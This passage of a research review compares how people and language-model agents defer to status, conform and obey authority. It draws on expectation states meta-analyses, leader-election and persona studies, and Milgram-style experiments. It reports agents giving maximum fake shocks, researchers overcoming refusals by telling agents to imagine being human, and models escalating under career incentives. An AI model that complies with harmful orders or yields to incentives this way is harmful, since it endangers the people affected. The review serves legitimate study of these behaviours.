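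Agents can't be relied on to do the weighting themselves. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on cases in which two peers had answered five earlier questions, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. They then swapped the peers' reliability on the final question. A model that trusted the peer with the better record should have failed almost every time. When the peers' reasoning was visible, accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +2.7 points, so the models were evidently judging the current responses and largely ignoring the peers' records.

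Batra and colleagues' models did respond to a peer's record, but the prompts included a description of how good that record was. Zhou and colleagues define the history as questions and responses without the correct answers, so a model has to work out for itself who was right. They got better results when the model assessed its peers from the history alone before seeing the new question and the peers' responses to it. On a programming test where peers gave only their answers, assessing them first raised the accuracy of an untrained Qwen 2.5 3B from 50.0% to 75.7%.

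An agent's track record can also give it status that doesn't reflect how much it knows. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, in which an agent's reputation improves when its vote matches the group's final decision. Agents with better reputations have more voting weight, so the decision is more likely to match their votes, which improves their reputations again. An agent that was lucky early on could therefore keep a high reputation without being more accurate than the others. Scoring votes against answers checked outside the group would prevent this but would require obtaining those answers.

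## How closely do the patterns match human status behaviour?

Like people, models generally give more weight to partners of higher rank or expertise, but the resemblance is weaker in the details. Gender and race labels affect models in roughly the reverse of the order seen in people, most models fail to reproduce how leaders and subordinates talk, and models differ greatly from one another. Few studies have given people and models the same status task. In the largest, a leader election, one model chose much as people did and another did not.

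### How much does status matter among people?

Expectation states researchers summarise each experiment with an equation:

P(S) = *m* + *q* × (expectation advantage)

P(S) is the probability that someone keeps their answer after a disagreement, the same measure as in the experiment with the sergeants. *m* is that probability when neither partner has an advantage, and *q* is how much it rises with each unit of advantage. If one partner has an advantage of 1, the other has −1.

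*Expectation States Theory and Research* (Kalkhoff and Thye, 2006) was the first formal meta-analysis of these experiments and combined 26 of them. *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (Thye and Kalkhoff, 2009) extended the list to 28. *q* was above zero in all 28, so the direction of the effect is among the firmest findings on human status. The median values were 0.63 for *m* and 0.095 for *q*. With those values, a person with an advantage of 1 keeps their answer 73% of the time and their partner does so 54% of the time, a gap of 19 points. A single attribute with no stated link to the task gives a much smaller advantage, and so a smaller gap.

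The size of the effect is less certain because it depends on how researchers run the experiment. The table gives simple averages of Thye and Kalkhoff's figures.

| Setting | Experiments | Average *m* | Average *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger's original procedure | 18 | 0.66 | 0.096 |
| Partners introduce themselves by video | 6 | 0.61 | 0.147 |
| Computerised version | 4 | 0.53 | 0.046 |

Expectations had about three times as much effect in the video experiments as in the computerised ones. The differences between settings remained significant after Thye and Kalkhoff adjusted for sample size, number of trials and the share of participants excluded. However, three of the four computerised experiments came from the group of Martha Foschi, who developed that version, so the group's topics or methods may explain part of the difference. Status had the least effect on people in the computerised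 version, which is the closest human counterpart to language models because they exchange only text.

Researchers also exclude participants who doubt the story about the partner or don't take the task seriously. Experiments that excluded an extra 10% of participants had an *m* about 2.7 points lower. The sergeants' experiment excluded nobody and had the highest *m* of the 28 experiments, at 0.79. Comparing models with the sergeants alone therefore makes people look more stubborn than they usually are.

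The equation assumes that an advantage makes one partner firmer by as much as it makes the other more yielding. Barkett's results, in which the senior label mattered most, do not show that models differ from people in this respect. With equal labels, the agents probably yielded in nearly every disagreement, so they had little room to yield more, whereas people in the median experiment yielded in only 37% of disagreements.

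### Why can't the percentages be compared?

Barkett's 35-point asymmetry is not directly comparable to the 6-point gap among sergeants who knew only their partner's rank. A sergeant counted as yielding only if he switched his answer from black to white or the reverse, while an agent could yield by changing its rating by 0.02. The sergeants' rate also covers only disagreements, and nobody told the sergeants whose judgement took precedence.

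A standardised effect size solves only a small part of this problem. Barkett uses Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

This measure, *h*, counts a gap near 0% or 100% as larger than the same gap near 50%. Barkett reports an *h* of 0.30 for the effect of the junior label. The sergeants' rank-only gap (81% against 75%) and the persuasion gap that Vijjini and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B (26.6% against 20.5%) both have an *h* of just under 0.15. These similar values don't show that rank affects Llama as much as it affected the sergeants, because the sergeants' percentages are how often men kept a visual judgement, while Llama's are how often a judge model thought an agent had become at least partly convinced in a conversation.

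Conformity rates are similarly hard to compare. Asch's participants followed a unanimous wrong majority on about 32% of critical trials, compared with 13.3% for the 12 models that Soffer and colleagues tested. But the people compared the lengths of lines, while the models answered exam questions that they had already got right alone, and that difference could easily explain the 19-point gap. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), even which answer the others gave affected how much models conformed.

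### Obedience to an experimenter

In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment at Yale, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the man was working with Milgram. All 40 volunteers went up to 300 volts, and 26 (65%) continued to the maximum of 450, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts. The experiment concerns authority to give orders more than status, but it and its variations are the best-known human evidence on legitimacy, people's acceptance that someone has the right to direct them.

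The 65% figure comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, the rate in his other variations ranged from 0% to 92.5%. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined data from 21 conditions and 740 participants and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. Eight features of the situation affected obedience, including the experimenter's legitimacy and distance from the volunteer.

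Many people obey in such experiments, but psychologists still disagree about why. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists several explanations, including a social norm against openly defying authority and a tendency to continue what one has started. Volunteers in recent experiments can be even more obedient under other procedures. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, only 27 of about 800 people disobeyed.

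Two attempts to repeat Milgram's experiment with models got very different results. In one, agents running on ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi models reached 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa said in an interview with CTech (*The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*). This is higher than Milgram's 65%, but with so few runs and people the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. When an agent refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, which probably raised the rate.

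Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 open models on a panel of 12 buttons. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 trials, or 20%. Three models accounted for 63 of these. LFM2-24B gave the final shock in 28 of its 30 trials, gpt-oss-20B in 20 and Gemma 3n in 15. The other eight each gave it once or never, so almost none of the models had a rate close to the average.

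Neither experiment compared the experimenter with an ordinary person giving the same orders, so neither shows that authority caused the obedience. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models partly repeat their earlier actions. When the program deleted the models' comments from the conversation history and kept only the words "PRESSED" and "REFUSE", the number of final shocks rose from 65 to 105, and DeepSeek V3's rose from none to 18 out of 30. This fits their suspicion, but the comments also contained the models' objections, so deleting them left the models with fewer reminders of the harm.

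The program also discarded any refusal in the wrong format and asked again, which could turn a refusal into compliance. Milgram's experimenter urged reluctant volunteers to continue, but he did not erase their refusals.

### People and models on the same task

#### Electing a leader

In Qian and colleagues' leader election, each group had two men and two people who did not identify as male. After a discussion, members rated how much they wanted to lead, and the group chose between the two members with the highest ratings. Everyone also completed a survival exercise alone, which showed who would have been the best leader.

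When names and pronouns were visible, people elected a man in 57 of 88 groups (64.8%), though men did no better at the exercise. When everyone had an animal alias, they elected a man in 54 of 99 groups (54.5%), which is compatible with no preference. The 10-point drop is only about 1.4 standard errors, so even the human evidence that visible gender caused the preference is weak.

With names visible, groups of Gemini agents elected the same person as the matching human group 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Gender alone can't explain this, because always choosing one of the two men at random would have matched the human choice in about 32% of groups. Gemini also had the human discussion and each participant's survey answers, which presumably helped. In a version with aliases and no personal profiles, the models matched people no better than chance.

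When names were visible, Claude's choices did not match those of people, and the leaders it chose scored on average 2% below the best member of their group, compared with 14.5% for leaders chosen by people. Qian and colleagues conclude that Claude made more meritocratic choices, but ties offer a simpler explanation. In 93% of Claude's groups, at least one man and one other member shared the top score, compared with 36% of human groups. At least half the members of those groups therefore had the top score, so random voting would often have picked one of them.

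The agents read human discussions instead of holding their own because trial conversations written by models had developed in ways not found in the human data. Gemini's success therefore shows only that it can sometimes predict whom people will choose.

#### Talking like a leader

In a 2014 study of humans, Ewa Kacewicz and colleagues found that leaders use "we" more than other group members, who use "I" more. Deng and Mihalcea (2025), in *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?*, put models through a similar procedure. They created 41 groups of four agents, randomly chose one agent in each group as leader, and had the group discuss a ranking for three rounds.

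The study tested 14 models with four persona prompts each, for a total of 56 combinations. Four combinations reproduced the human pattern for "I", four reproduced it for "we", and none reproduced both. All three Llama 3.1 models reversed the human pattern for "I" with every prompt. GPT-4o's use of "I" resembled the human pattern at first, but not after the model was given extra steps for reflection and planning.

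Vijjini and colleagues found the human pattern clearly in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They used newer models, but also a different method, in which agents talked in pairs and had detailed job personas. Testing the same models with both methods would show which difference matters.

#### Twelve classic studies

The broadest comparison does not include a status experiment. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, put ten models through 12 classic human studies on subjects such as bargaining, judgement and favouritism towards one's own group. One of their measures is:

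effect consistency = correlation between human and model effect sizes × accuracy of the overall scale

Because the human results contain some chance variation, even a perfect imitation would score only about 0.93. The best score was 0.265, from Claude Haiku 4.5 when prompted to act as a human participant. Its overall scale was nearly right, at 0.90, but the correlation was only 0.29, because effects that were large in people were often not large in the model.

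The same weakness would matter in research on status. A model could match the average human response to status but respond strongly to a job title and weakly to education when people do the reverse. Using larger models might not help, since Liu and colleagues found that size did not predict a better match.

### Does a similar result mean a similar process?

Deng and Mihalcea also asked the models directly whether leaders or subordinates use each kind of pronoun more. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B answered correctly for "I" in all six versions of the question, but never showed the pattern in conversation. Liu and colleagues similarly found that models could usually recognise the classic studies whose results they failed to reproduce. Reading about a human tendency is evidently not enough to make a model behave that way, but a model whose behaviour does match could be reproducing what it has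 read.

A persona can also affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, gave three models personas from different social and economic backgrounds. All three expressed preferences that varied with the persona, such as how to spend a windfall and whether to take risks. On 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered everything correctly with every persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% with poorer personas and 91% with richer ones, the opposite of the human pattern, and a larger repetition confirmed the reversal.

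Suresh concludes that models drop their assigned identities when a question has a correct answer. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the questions may have been too easy to reveal any difference. Still, a researcher who had looked only at preferences would have overestimated how fully the models adopted those identities.

People defer partly from motives that models may lack. For example, people can yield to look reasonable, while *Who Do LLMs Trust?* points out that models do not feel approval or embarrassment as people do. Expectation states theory offers a stricter test of similarity than whether the senior partner usually prevails. A similar process would be much more plausible if, even with new tasks and invented characteristics, each extra cue added less influence than the one before and models ignored characteristics they believed to be unrelated to the task.

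### Feature by feature

| Feature | People | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | Those expected to do better have more influence | Usually the same for rank and expertise | Broad match |
| Size | Varies with the procedure | Varies with the model, prompt and measure | Not comparable across tasks |
| Irrelevant characteristics | Rank can influence unrelated judgements | Audit labels count, but gender and race work in roughly the reverse order | Partial match |
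| Spread to new tasks | Standing can carry over | The main experiments did not follow an agent's standing from one task to another | Unknown |
| Persistence | Orders are fairly stable once formed | Assigned titles still matter after 15 turns, but leaders without assigned ranks often change | Partial match |
| Legitimacy | Affects obedience | Conformity did not rise steadily with the authority behind a norm | Unclear |
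| Competition for rank | People want status for themselves | The main experiments did not measure it | Unknown |
| Cost of stepping out of place | Criticism and rejection | The main experiments did not measure it | Unknown |
| Leaders' and subordinates' language | Leaders use "we" more and "I" less | Depends on the model and the set-up | Mostly differs |

Among the irrelevant characteristics, the safety audit comes closest to the sergeants' rank, though it at least implies that somebody has checked the agent.

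It is unclear whether models respond to legitimacy as people do, because the human and model studies measured different things. Milgram's volunteers decided whether to follow an order, while the agents in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* decided whether to voice an objection. Giving models the same order from an experimenter, a fellow participant and a passer-by would be a more direct test.

Competition and penalties help hold human hierarchies together. Ridgeway and Nakagawa argue that each member wants as much status as possible but wants everyone else to defer to whoever is likely to contribute most, so members press one another to defer. A low-ranking member who claims to be more competent faces scepticism, and one who refuses to defer risks rejection. To test for this in models, researchers could have a junior agent correct its senior, then see whether the other agents give less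 weight to the junior's next answer. If they did so even when the correction was right, they would be penalising the challenge rather than a mistake.

Wang comes closest to testing how models respond to personal stakes, though with human challengers. Most models escalated the matter when there was a career inducement. This result shows how models respond to an incentive, but not whether they would penalise another agent for speaking out of turn.

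### Should researchers use models to simulate people?

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai proposed "Turing Experiments" in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023). In these experiments, a model simulates a representative sample of participants instead of a single person. They wanted to see which human findings a model could reproduce and where it consistently distorted them. Their simulation of Milgram's experiment, run on a GPT-3-era model, reproduced the broad pattern of obedience.

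Language models are attractive stand-ins for human participants partly because repeating Milgram's procedure with unsuspecting people raises serious ethical problems. To avoid these problems, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, worked with 14 professional actors who developed characters and then entered the experiment. Researchers can also run a model as a participant thousands of times, changing a single word between runs, and make comparisons that are impossible with people. For example, Qian and colleagues could remove every detail of an agent's identity, including gender, which a human participant cannot forget.

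Supporters can also point to some matches, such as Gemini's choice of leaders, and to signs that better descriptions of participants help. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, adding participants' demographic details brought nine of ten models closer to the human conclusions. Adding a longer life story did not consistently improve the results further.

The main objection is that researchers need human results to know whether a simulation is right. Gemini and Claude both produced plausible elections, and only a comparison with human groups showed that Gemini's choices were closer to people's. Combining models does not solve this, because a mixture of all ten models in *HumanStudy-Bench* did worse than the typical single model.

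A simulation can also produce group differences that are absent in people. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) compared people and models with different cultural outlooks in a game about a settlement on Mars. Individualist players earned similar points in the human and simulated games, but communitarian players did much worse in the simulation. The simulated groups also differed in how much they spent on the settlement's shared systems, while the human groups did not differ significantly.

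The same instruction can have opposite effects on people and AI agents. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports this result for people and GPT agents given the same traffic warning. A traffic planner who simulated only agents would have wrongly predicted how people would react.

Models are useful for testing an experiment's wording or finding possible effects to test on people. But they are a poor guide to how much status matters in a human group, or even to whose status is higher. Someone who used the agents in Li and colleagues' experiments to predict whose arguments would prevail in a racially mixed committee might get the order backwards.
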